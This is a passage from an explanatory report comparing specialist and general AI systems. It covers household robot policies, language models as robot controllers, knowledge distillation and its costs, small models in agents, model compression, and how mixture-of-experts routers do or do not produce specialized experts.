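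The complete system succeeded in only 32.05 percent of episodes on the benchmark's hidden tests, which is a further reason for caution. The team blames a memory limit, which forced it to replace the 27-billion-parameter general model that corrects mistakes with a 2-billion-parameter one. The smaller model is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the bank had reached 40.60 percent on the public tests without any such model. The hidden tests may have been harder, the memory limit may have affected the bank as well, or the team may have chosen policies that suited the public tests too closely. The team gives no hidden-test score for the shared policy, so the bank's lead on those tests is unknown.

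The same project also found strong evidence of transfer between tasks. On a set of 12 tasks, a policy that started from a general vision-language model and was then trained on those tasks succeeded in 13.33 percent of episodes. Starting from a policy pretrained on all 100 tasks raised this to 39.72 percent. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since the 100 tasks included the 12. But a policy trained on several tasks also recovered from a mistake that the demonstrations for its current task didn't cover. It dropped a boxing glove on the way to the washing machine, picked it up and finished the wash.

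Broad training may still be useful despite the specialists' lead. The team proposes keeping most of the network shared and adding small specialist parts for different kinds of movement, with a router to choose among them. It also suggests distilling the separate policies into one model. No one has tested either idea with equal parameter counts and equal computation.

### General language models as robot controllers

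By late 2026, general language models were doing surprisingly well at controlling robots, usually by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

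GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 episodes, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. The piano and abacus tasks require working out the right answer and then making a few precise movements. Knowing what to do helps less with laundry, because it is soft and changes shape with every grasp.

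These results can't be compared directly with the 27 or 41 percent on the household benchmark, because the robots, the tasks and the practice allowed differ. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, offers a closer comparison. The company combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

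Progress on real robots has also been fast. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF ran GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, 30 times each. It succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

General ability may not fully explain Astra's success at robot control. Playground finds that models with higher coding scores usually control robots better, but Astra does far better than its coding scores predict. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their general models for robots. If so, the winning system is still a generalist, but with specialist training, like the version of Gemini that won gold at the mathematics olympiad.

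A general model's performance also depends on what it controls. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Such a controller is a module in Bostrom's sense, since a language model can use it without being able to balance the robot itself.

### An exception or an earlier stage

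Robotics looks more like an earlier stage than a lasting exception, but a shortage of data can't by itself explain why the shared household policy lost. Both designs drew on the same demonstrations, and a specialist can't gain from having fewer of them. More likely, the shared policy was too small, or had too little training on each task, to learn all 100 well. The Open X-Embodiment results also suggest this. *Being-M0.7* (2026), a study of a humanoid policy, offers more tentative evidence. Its full model did better on two tasks than a version that had only language as context, but worse on a third that looked similar. The study suggests that interference from joint training may be the reason, and that more capacity might help.

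Data could still matter indirectly, because with only a few hundred demonstrations, engineers can't simply make robot policies as large as language models. A very large network may memorize the demonstrations instead of learning movements that work in a new kitchen. The best test would be a shared policy with as many parameters as all the specialist policies combined and the same amount of training. If it still performed much worse than the specialists, size alone would not seem to explain interference in robotics.

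Another recent experiment weakens the case for strictly separating the parts of a robot policy. Many policies join a vision-language model to an "action expert", which produces the movements. Engineers often block the action expert's gradients from reaching the vision-language model because they fear damaging what it has already learned. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) compared four training methods and found that the robot made the most progress on its tasks when these gradients could pass through. Its progress was about 1.7 times that achieved with a method that blocked the gradients and also trained the vision-language model to predict movements. But the experiment covered only three tasks, and its robot data came mainly from a 350-hour collection, while the developers of π0.5, a leading robot policy, used more than 10,000 hours.

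Specialist controllers have a more secure advantage in speed. The household policies ran on a single graphics processor and controlled the robot 30 times a second. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on using language models to operate robots, warns of long delays between commands because the models are slow and internet connections add to the wait. On one benchmark with real robots, Playground reports that the best language model fully completed only a tenth of the hardest tasks, and that each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115. Playground calculates that these figures would fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if progress since September continued for another year. Three minutes might be acceptable for packing a parcel, but a robot that has to catch a falling cup would still need a fast controller of its own.

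## Small specialist models distilled from large ones

Cost and speed favor specialists in ordinary language work too. A company that sorts thousands of customer emails an hour doesn't need to pay for a model that can also prove theorems. Distillation lets engineers copy part of a large model's ability into a much smaller one, as Tencent did when it trained Hunyuan-MT on translations by several large models. These small models are probably the closest thing in machine learning to the cheap hired modules of the outsourcing scenario, except that they are derived from the kind of generalist they would replace.

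### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described the method for networks that recognize images and speech. Such a network gives each possible label a score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels.

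Suppose a large network, the teacher, looks at a photograph of a BMW and can choose among three labels. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. With invented scores of 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 76.6% |
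| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 17.1% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 6.3% |

At T = 1, the teacher's output is hardly more informative than the plain label "BMW". At T = 4, the answers rank in the same order, but the two wrong ones have enough probability to affect training. These softened probabilities are called soft targets.

The small network, the student, looks at the same photograph and computes its own probabilities at the same temperature. Training then lowers a loss with two parts:

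loss = (1 − w) × T² × C_soft + w × C_hard

C_soft measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at temperature T. C_hard measures how far they are from the correct label at temperature 1, and its weight, w, usually works best when fairly low. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of C_soft by a factor of about T², and the factor T² compensates for this. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

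A student that starts with equal scores gives each label a probability of one third. The plain label pushes BMW up and pushes the other two down equally hard. The soft targets also push BMW up, but they push carrot down about 1.7 times as hard as garbage truck. The student therefore learns something from one photograph about how BMWs, trucks and carrots resemble one another, which would take many photographs to learn from labels alone.

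Soft targets also pass on the way the teacher generalizes. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. The teacher had been trained on digits shifted by a pixel or two, and the student got much of the benefit without seeing any shifted digits. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

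The effect was also large in speech recognition. A network trained on 3 percent of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5 percent of sound frames correctly. With soft targets for the same data, it reached 57.0 percent, close to the 58.9 percent of a network trained on all the data. The teacher still needed all the data, so distillation only reduced the amount needed to pass its knowledge on to another network.

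### DeepSeek-R1's students

Makers of language models often use a simpler kind of distillation, in which the teacher generates written answers and engineers fine-tune the student on them. This text leaves out the teacher's probabilities but includes every step of a worked solution, which gives the student much more information than a final answer alone.

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which it uses for each token. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on R1's answers, using 800,000 examples according to *RLKD* (2025). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the students' official scores on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest for school students, and on MATH-500, a set of easier problems:

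| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead of distillation | 47.0 | 91.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter student did far better than a model that DeepSeek built from the same base with reinforcement learning alone. GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024, scored 9.3 percent on the same contest, but it answered without long reasoning, which explains much of the 7-billion student's lead over it. Another team later applied reinforcement learning to the 32-billion student and raised its score to 79.7 percent, level with the teacher.

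These scores are approximate. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports 37 percent for the 7-billion-parameter student and 83 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. The students are also only loosely specialists. They are best at mathematics and code, and the 7-billion-parameter one started from a model already specialized in mathematics, but they can attempt other tasks.

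These distilled specialists became outdated quickly. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter student averages 33.7 percent across eight sets of contest problems, while a newer specialist, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra mathematical training on a newer base, averages 50.1 percent. The older specialist still outscores the general 8-billion-parameter model in the same comparison, which averages 18.4 percent.

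### Small models inside agents

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls other software. Most of the steps are much narrower than the task. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues that an agent uses only a small part of a general model's ability and needs answers in one strict format that software can read. A fine-tuned model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters should be able to handle these steps. The paper estimates that running a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as running one with 7 billion.

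"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also estimates that specialists could take over 60 percent of the calls to large models in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent in the workflow program Open Operator, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. All three are open-source agents. The NVIDIA researchers based these figures on their judgment of which kinds of call looked routine. They didn't replace the calls and measure the result, so the figures are informed guesses.

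The paper also outlines how a firm could make the change. The firm records its agent's calls to the large model, removes private information, and groups the calls by task. It then chooses a small model for each common task and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples, so the large model's ordinary use supplies the training data for its replacements. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The firm can also distill the large model's outputs. Finally, it retrains the small models periodically as usage changes.

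*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new chip, lists other narrow jobs for small models that support a large one. A guard model sorts messages into fixed categories, such as safe and unsafe, and a draft model speeds up one particular large model by guessing its next few tokens. The chip's designers want to sell hardware for small models, so they have a reason to favor them, but the jobs they list are narrow.

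### The tool-selection study

The most direct recent test is *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), by Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. They trained small models to choose which software tools an agent needs for a request. A request for a flight and a hotel, for example, requires two tools from a catalogue of 1,419.

The small model first splits the request into steps. A keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. To train it, the researchers had Llama-4-Maverick, a general model from Meta, write example plans and the reasoning behind each choice. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

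The reward for a plan was the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of steps that lead the search to a needed tool. Recall is the share of needed tools that the search finds, with a tool in second place counting as half, one in third place as a third, and so on. If a plan has two steps for two needed tools, and the search ranks one tool first and the other second, precision is 1 and recall is 0.75, so the reward is about 0.86. The reward for choosing a tool was 1 if the tool was right and 0 otherwise.

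In the final test, a request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. The trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded on 37.6, 40.3 and 41.5 percent of requests, respectively. Llama-4-Maverick, the teacher, reached 30.6 percent with the best of four prompting methods. A student can outperform its teacher when trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices whether or not the teacher would have made them.

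Maverick was a fairly weak model to compare against. Meta released it in April 2025, a year and a half before the study. It has 402 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, about twice as many as the largest student. It also did badly with the students' own procedure, succeeding on 10.1 percent of requests, while an untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 20.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues note that existing systems use models such as Claude or ChatGPT for this job, but they tested neither. Their study shows that training matters more than size for this task, at least up to Maverick's level, but not that a small specialist beats the best generalists.

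The test also used the same catalogue of tools the students had practiced on. On a catalogue eight times larger, with mostly new tools, the best student's success rate fell to 25.8 percent, and its lead over Maverick shrank from 11 points to 5. The student kept clear leads on two sets of requests that needed only one tool each, from an unfamiliar field. On TaskBench, where requests from new fields need several tools, Maverick scored 80.6 percent and the student 72.8. That is a difference of only eight requests out of 103, but Zhou and colleagues think that planning probably requires some knowledge of the field. If so, the student learned to choose tools in general, but its ability to plan depended partly on the tools it had practiced on.

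### How far a model can shrink

A buyer who wants a cheaper model can also compress a general one. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido et al., 2026) describes a contest in which ten teams shrank the same general model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which takes up 22.7 gibibytes of storage uncompressed. The organizers ran each compressed version to measure how well it still translated.

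The most reliable method was quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. It reduced the model to about a quarter of its size with almost no loss in translation quality. Some teams also removed the part that processes images and the vocabulary for scripts the contest didn't use, which saved a little more. Quantization keeps every parameter and doesn't specialize the model, so much of the saving was available to someone who wanted to keep a generalist.

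Removing large parts of the network sharply reduced translation quality. On Czech to German, the original model scored 56.3 on the main automatic quality measure. One team replaced large tables of parameters with smaller approximations, then distilled the original model into the result, and scored 31.5. Another team compressed the model to 2.3 gibibytes and scored 27.9. Distillation and light fine-tuning didn't restore the lost quality. The contest rules may have made this harder, since WMT26 (2026) required any student model in this part of the contest to be cut from Gemma itself.

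A second part of the contest allowed other models, and there distillation did much better. The company Tilde distilled a 30-billion-parameter model into a Czech–German specialist with 15 billion, then distilled that into one with 8 billion. After quantization, the smallest specialist took up 5.3 gibibytes and scored 58.0, slightly above the uncompressed Gemma 3. Gemma 4 12B, a newer general model, scored 58.7 after quantization but took up 9.6 gibibytes, nearly twice as much. All these scores are provisional, because Gowda and colleagues had only automatic measures that work without a human translation, and they warn that systems can exploit such measures.

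In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied the limits of distillation more systematically, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a small model trained in the ordinary way always catches up with a distilled one given enough data and computation. Distillation is more efficient only below a certain level of data and computation, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

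The second condition follows from the amount of computation the teacher requires. As a rule of thumb, a network needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token, and 6 to learn from it. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and learned from 200 billion tokens. If training the student takes 1 unit of computation, producing the teacher's probabilities takes about 3.3 units, and training the teacher takes 20. That is too much computation to justify for one student. But a company that sells access to the teacher has already done the 20 units of training, and can spread them over as many students as it likes.

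Busbridge and colleagues found a capacity gap, where a student gets worse once its teacher is too far ahead, because it can no longer match the teacher's predictions. For a very small specialist, last year's generalist may therefore be as good a teacher as this year's. These experiments concern pretraining on general English text, so the exact thresholds may not hold for a specialist fine-tuned for one job, but its teacher also takes compute to train and run.

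### When a specialist pays for itself

If making a specialist costs F and it saves s on each query, it pays for itself after F / s queries. Suppose that F is $20,000, the general model costs 1 cent per query and the specialist 0.1 cent. The saving is 0.9 cents, so the specialist has to answer about 2.2 million queries. If the general model gets cheaper and nothing else changes, the number rises quickly:

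| General model's price per query | Saving per query | Queries needed to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.9 cents | 2.2 million |
| 0.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 5 million |
| 0.2 cents | 0.1 cents | 20 million |
| 0.11 cents | 0.01 cents | 200 million |
| 0.1 cents | none | never |

Prices usually fall while the specialist is in use. Suppose the general model's price halves every year and the specialist's stays the same. The saving per query is then 0.9 cents in the first year, 0.4 in the second, 0.15 in the third and 0.025 in the fourth, after which the general model is cheaper. A firm with 1 million queries a year saves $14,750 in total and never recovers its $20,000. It would need about 1.36 million queries a year to break even. Cheaper hardware would lower the specialist's price too, but the saving per query shrinks even when both prices fall at the same rate.

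Judging by real prices, 1 cent already seems high for a short question. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) calculates that answering a million questions from a mathematics test cost $1,399 with DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, and $60 with Llama 3.1 8B. At that difference, a $20,000 specialist would need to answer about 15 million questions to recover its cost. It would also need to be much more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B without specialist training, which got 14.5 percent right, compared with 81.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

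The same price list allows a rough check of NVIDIA's estimate that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to run. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters cost 88 cents per million tokens, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion cost 10 cents, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion cost 30 cents. The large model was only about 3 to 9 times as expensive. Prices include more than computation, and the gap may be smaller than NVIDIA's estimate because a generalist's machines stay busy serving many customers, while a specialist's may stand idle between requests. The NVIDIA paper takes this objection seriously. It also mentions the cost of setting up servers and paying people to run them, and says that "the jury is still out" on whether these costs outweigh the savings.

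F can be much lower than $20,000. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a small local model matched a commercial one after training on about 4,000 labeled examples, and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with 11,274. If a label costs 50 cents (an invented figure), 4,000 of them cost $2,000. A firm that saves the original 0.9 cents per query would recover the $2,000 after about 220,000 queries.

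Low volume can be a harder problem, because a specialist that is rarely used may not save enough to cover the cost of building it. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) calculates that diagnosing 10,000 cases a year costs $72 with a small medical model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that volume, a clinic that spent $20,000 building a small model to replace Gemini would recover the money in about 357 years. It makes far more sense for one company to build the specialist and sell it to thousands of clinics. This is close to Bostrom's market in modules, where the seller of an arithmetic module can spread its costs over many buyers.

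A specialist also has to compete with small general models, which the buyer doesn't have to pay to build. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, OpenAI's cheaper general models, scored conversations almost as accurately as the best models tested, even without extra reasoning. Where this is true, the price in the table to compare with the specialist's is that of the cheapest adequate generalist, and the specialist's advantage may be very small.

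### A lasting share of the work or a temporary product

This evidence could mean that specialists will take most routine work. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) go further and propose replacing the single large generalist with "societies" of small expert models. A small general model would split each question and send the parts to experts in fields such as law or biochemistry. Belova and colleagues expect this to use far less energy, and they want organizations to be able to replace one expert without retraining the others.

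The other reading is that specialists are short-lived products of a generalist, and that somebody has to keep renewing them. The cases here mostly fit this reading. R1's students and the tool-selection models all began as someone else's pretrained models and learned from a large general one. As early as 2015, Hinton and colleagues started their 61 image specialists from a generalist's parameters, partly because specialists trained on a narrow set of examples overfit easily. They also used the generalist to choose which specialists to consult for each image. Some laboratories now train specialists separately and distill them back into one general model.

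Draft models depend most clearly on a large model, since their whole job is to predict what one particular large model will write. When the company replaces that model, the old draft model predicts less accurately and probably needs retraining. Other distilled models don't get worse when large models change. R1's 7-billion-parameter student fell behind because newer models improved, while its own ability stayed the same. That counts as losing in a contest, but a firm that needs 98 percent of its invoices in the right folder has no reason to replace a model that already achieves this, unless the invoices change.

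Belova and colleagues propose generating training examples from knowledge graphs, which record facts and the relations between them, and from formal languages such as Lean, instead of from a large model. If this worked across many fields, new specialists would no longer need a large generalist as a teacher. But someone has to build the knowledge graphs, and the proposal still needs a small general model in front of the specialists. In fields where the important knowledge is hard to write down as facts and relations, a generalist trained on a wide range of text may remain a cheaper source of training examples.

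The two readings are compatible, because the first is about which models are used day to day and the second is about where new models come from. Specialists could answer 90 percent of all queries even if every one of them was distilled from a generalist that answered the rest.

The first reading has less support in usage data than in the price comparisons. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Price and usage were only weakly related. Expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained heavily used, while cheaper open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen also processed a great deal of text. The study concludes that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand. This suggests that many customers will pay extra for a strong generalist, but it doesn't show that they ignore price, since the expensive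 models are often better.

The cheap models in these data are mostly generalists too, so the figures provide little direct evidence about specialists. A company that runs its own fine-tuned model has no reason to send those queries through OpenRouter, so the specialists that matter most to the first reading would be missing. Better evidence would come from companies' own records of how many calls their specialists handle and how long they keep each one before replacing it.

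## Mixture-of-experts models: specialization inside one network

Small specialists save money because a routine question doesn't need a whole large model. Many of the largest language models now save money another way, by using only part of the network at a time. The parts are called experts, but each is a small piece of one network, unlike the hired modules of the outsourcing scenario, and its specialty is often hard to identify.

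### How a router chooses experts

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, the token's state, and passes it through dozens of layers. In each layer, the attention part moves information between tokens, so that the state for "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward part. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that part with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. Unlike a help desk's router, which chooses among whole models, this router chooses among parts of a layer.

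Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a certain token. If the layer keeps the top two, it skips the other two entirely and turns the remaining scores into weights:

first expert: e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73

second expert: e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 0.27

Both experts process the token, and the layer adds 0.73 times the first output and 0.27 times the second to the token's state. If the first expert outputs 0.5 for some number in the state and the second outputs −0.2, that number rises by about 0.31. The router scores the next token separately, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

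*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much larger example, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token. The design saves computation but not memory, because the model may use any of its parameters for the next token. The specialists that DeepSeek trained separately and merged into V4 are whole models, not experts in the mixture-of-experts sense.

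### From dividing a task to cheap capacity

The idea goes back to "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts", a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to avoid interference between subtasks, so they had several small networks compete for the training examples. The network that did best on an example learned the most from it, and each network came to specialize in its own kind of example. When trained to distinguish vowels, the system divided the task into parts simple enough for very small networks.

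Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had a different aim in 2017: to enlarge networks without a matching rise in computation. Larger networks usually predict text better, but a larger dense network needs more computation for every token. They built networks with up to 137 billion parameters, enormous at the time, that used only a few experts from a large pool for each token. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert, and passed a trillion parameters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) confirms that efficiency is still the main reason for using the design.

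### Why balanced use works against specialization

Without some correction, a router tends to send almost everything to a few experts. An expert that starts out slightly better gets more tokens, improves with practice and then gets even more. The others learn little. To prevent this, engineers usually add a second loss to the one for predicting text:

balance loss = n × Σ f_i × P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, even use gives a loss of 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets 70 percent of the tokens and the others get 10 percent each, with matching probabilities, the loss is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08.

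Using all the experts equally conflicts with specialization when the training program calculates this loss on only a few documents at a time. If a batch consists of four court judgments, for example, equal use spreads legal text over all the experts, so none can become the legal expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) ran into this problem in *EMO* when they tried to train experts that specialize by subject, and their training became unstable. They solved it by calculating the loss over a much larger and more varied set of documents, which lets some experts work on court judgments while others work on recipes.

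Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They write each token's state as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξ varies by token. They prove that a load-balancing router must let μ affect every expert's score equally, so μ has no influence on which experts are chosen. In a batch of court judgments, μ would include whatever marks the text as legal. This may explain an earlier finding that models balanced on small batches used the same experts for every topic. But the proof leaves out the loss for predicting text, so real routers should show only part of the effect.

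DeepSeek-V4 balances the load across experts mainly without an added loss, though it also applies a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In its first several layers, a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token alone, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a geography essay as in a mortgage contract. Experts in these layers can specialize in certain words but hardly in subjects, which suggests that DeepSeek doesn't consider subject specialists essential, at least in the early layers.

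### What the experts specialize in

In 2024 the French company Mistral tested whether the experts in Mixtral, a model that uses two of eight experts in each layer, specialize by subject. The model used the experts in very similar proportions for biology and philosophy papers. Its choice of experts was more clearly related to form, such as the indentation in computer code. Mixtral may be unusual, though. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think its lack of specialization probably comes from sparse upcycling, in which engineers make the experts by copying the feed-forward part of an existing dense model, so they all start out the same.

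DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's design from the same year, encourages specialization in two ways. First, it uses more and smaller experts, which allows more combinations for about the same computation. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. Second, it has shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), Mistral looked for specialization by comparing routing across subjects, while DeepSeek measured the effect of excluding the top experts. If performance drops sharply without them, the remaining experts probably can't do the same work.

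Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much experts specialize. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on exam questions from nine fields. In the layers it lists, two to five experts together received between 30 and 70 percent of the routing weight, whatever the field. The paper calls this group a "standing committee". The group appeared even in a DeepSeek model whose shared experts should have made it unnecessary.

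*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert specialization, found more separation. Its domain isolation score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's pattern of expert use and those of the other domains. A score of 0 means the domain uses the same experts as the others in the same proportions, and 1 means it shares no experts with them. Three Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on the domain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.22 to 0.40, and GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored 0.26 to 0.42.

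Both studies included versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, so their results probably differ because they measured routing at different points. By default, the committee study recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end in much the same way. The DBES study recorded routing at every token the models wrote in reply. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts on different subjects can activate nearly the same experts while a model reads them, but that expert use diverges once the model starts writing. The committee may therefore result partly from how the study measured routing.

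A high isolation score doesn't by itself make a model better. The DBES paper calls specialization necessary for good performance, but across the three models it compared, higher isolation accompanied better results in code and mathematics and not in some other fields. The paper also describes fine-tuning a Qwen3 model while encouraging it to send medical and legal text to certain experts. The model's accuracy in those fields rose from 66 to 94.48 percent, a gain of 28 percentage points, although the paper calls it an absolute gain of 42.8 percent. The comparison seems to be with the model before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same text might have achieved much of the gain.

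Researchers have also tried to describe what individual experts do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee had a language model label each of several hundred experts from the texts where that expert had the largest effect. The labels described narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that each expert has many unrelated jobs. For every expert in one layer of two models, they took the 20 text features that best predicted its use and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for a random selection and one for an expert with a single subject.

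These results can be reconciled, because a label based on an expert's strongest effects can be accurate and still miss its other functions. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combining unrelated functions may even be efficient, because topics that rarely occur together seldom interfere with each other. For example, an expert could handle both cookery and tax law with little interference, while one that handled both tax law and contract law would often need to do both at once.

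Subject specialization is easier to see in the individual neurons inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by their contribution to the output on text from a given domain. In six models, the top 6.25 percent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15 to 24 percent between samples from different domains. Neurons specific to one domain clustered in certain experts, but those experts also served other domains. Extracting only the medical part of such a model would therefore mean taking pieces of many experts.

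### What happens when researchers remove experts

Removing experts tests whether the model needs them, which routing patterns alone can't show. Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The model's accuracy on exam questions fell from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer, and it gave no answer to more than a third of them. Guessing among four options would get about 25 percent right, so the model seems to have lost the ability to answer properly, not just some of its knowledge. The team didn't compare this with blocking the same number of other experts, so the damage may not be specific to the committee.

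Another small open model, *OLMoE*, uses 8 of 64 experts in each layer, but evidently relies heavily on the top experts in a given layer for only a few tokens. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven experts with the highest weights in one layer at a time. The median loss rose by less than 0.02, which means the probability the model gave to the correct next token typically fell by less than 2 percent. But when the last tested layer lost its top seven experts, that probability fell to about a fourteenth of its original value or less for the worst-affected 5 percent of tokens.

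Single facts can also depend on particular experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for these experts using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching off the experts linked to a question made the model lose the answer much more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. Switching off experts linked to a different question did only slightly more damage than switching off random ones, so most of the experts behind a fact are not ones the model needs for everything.

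The most direct test of whether a model contains usable modules is to keep only the experts for one domain. Wang, Bhagia and Min did this with a standard model with 128 experts per layer and 14 billion total parameters. They used a small set of sample questions to choose the experts for each subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept a quarter of the experts and by about 15 when they kept an eighth. Fine-tuning the reduced model didn't close the gap.

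The same researchers then trained EMO, a model with the same design but a different routing rule. During training, the router selects a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens must use experts from that pool. Since a document usually has one main subject, experts that are used together come to specialize in the same subjects, without any document labels. Keeping a quarter of EMO's experts reduced performance by only about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth reduced it by about 3. In the standard model, tokens with similar routing formed groups such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's groups included health and US politics.

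The researchers say that the full EMO matches the standard model, but it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests, including 12.0 against 13.9 percent on grade-school mathematics problems. Making modules usable may therefore slightly reduce overall quality. Even so, it seems the standard model's experts are hard to separate mainly because of how engineers train them. A mixture-of-experts network can have parts that work fairly well without the rest if its developers plan for this from the start.

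### Experts trained apart and joined later

Branch-Train-MiX, a method that researchers at Meta presented in 2024, makes experts from separately trained models. Engineers copy one pretrained model several times and train each copy on a different field, such as mathematics or code. They then merge the copies into a single model, using the copies' feed-forward layers as the experts and averaging their attention layers. The merged model still needs further training on data from all the fields, so engineers cannot just add a finished expert to it.

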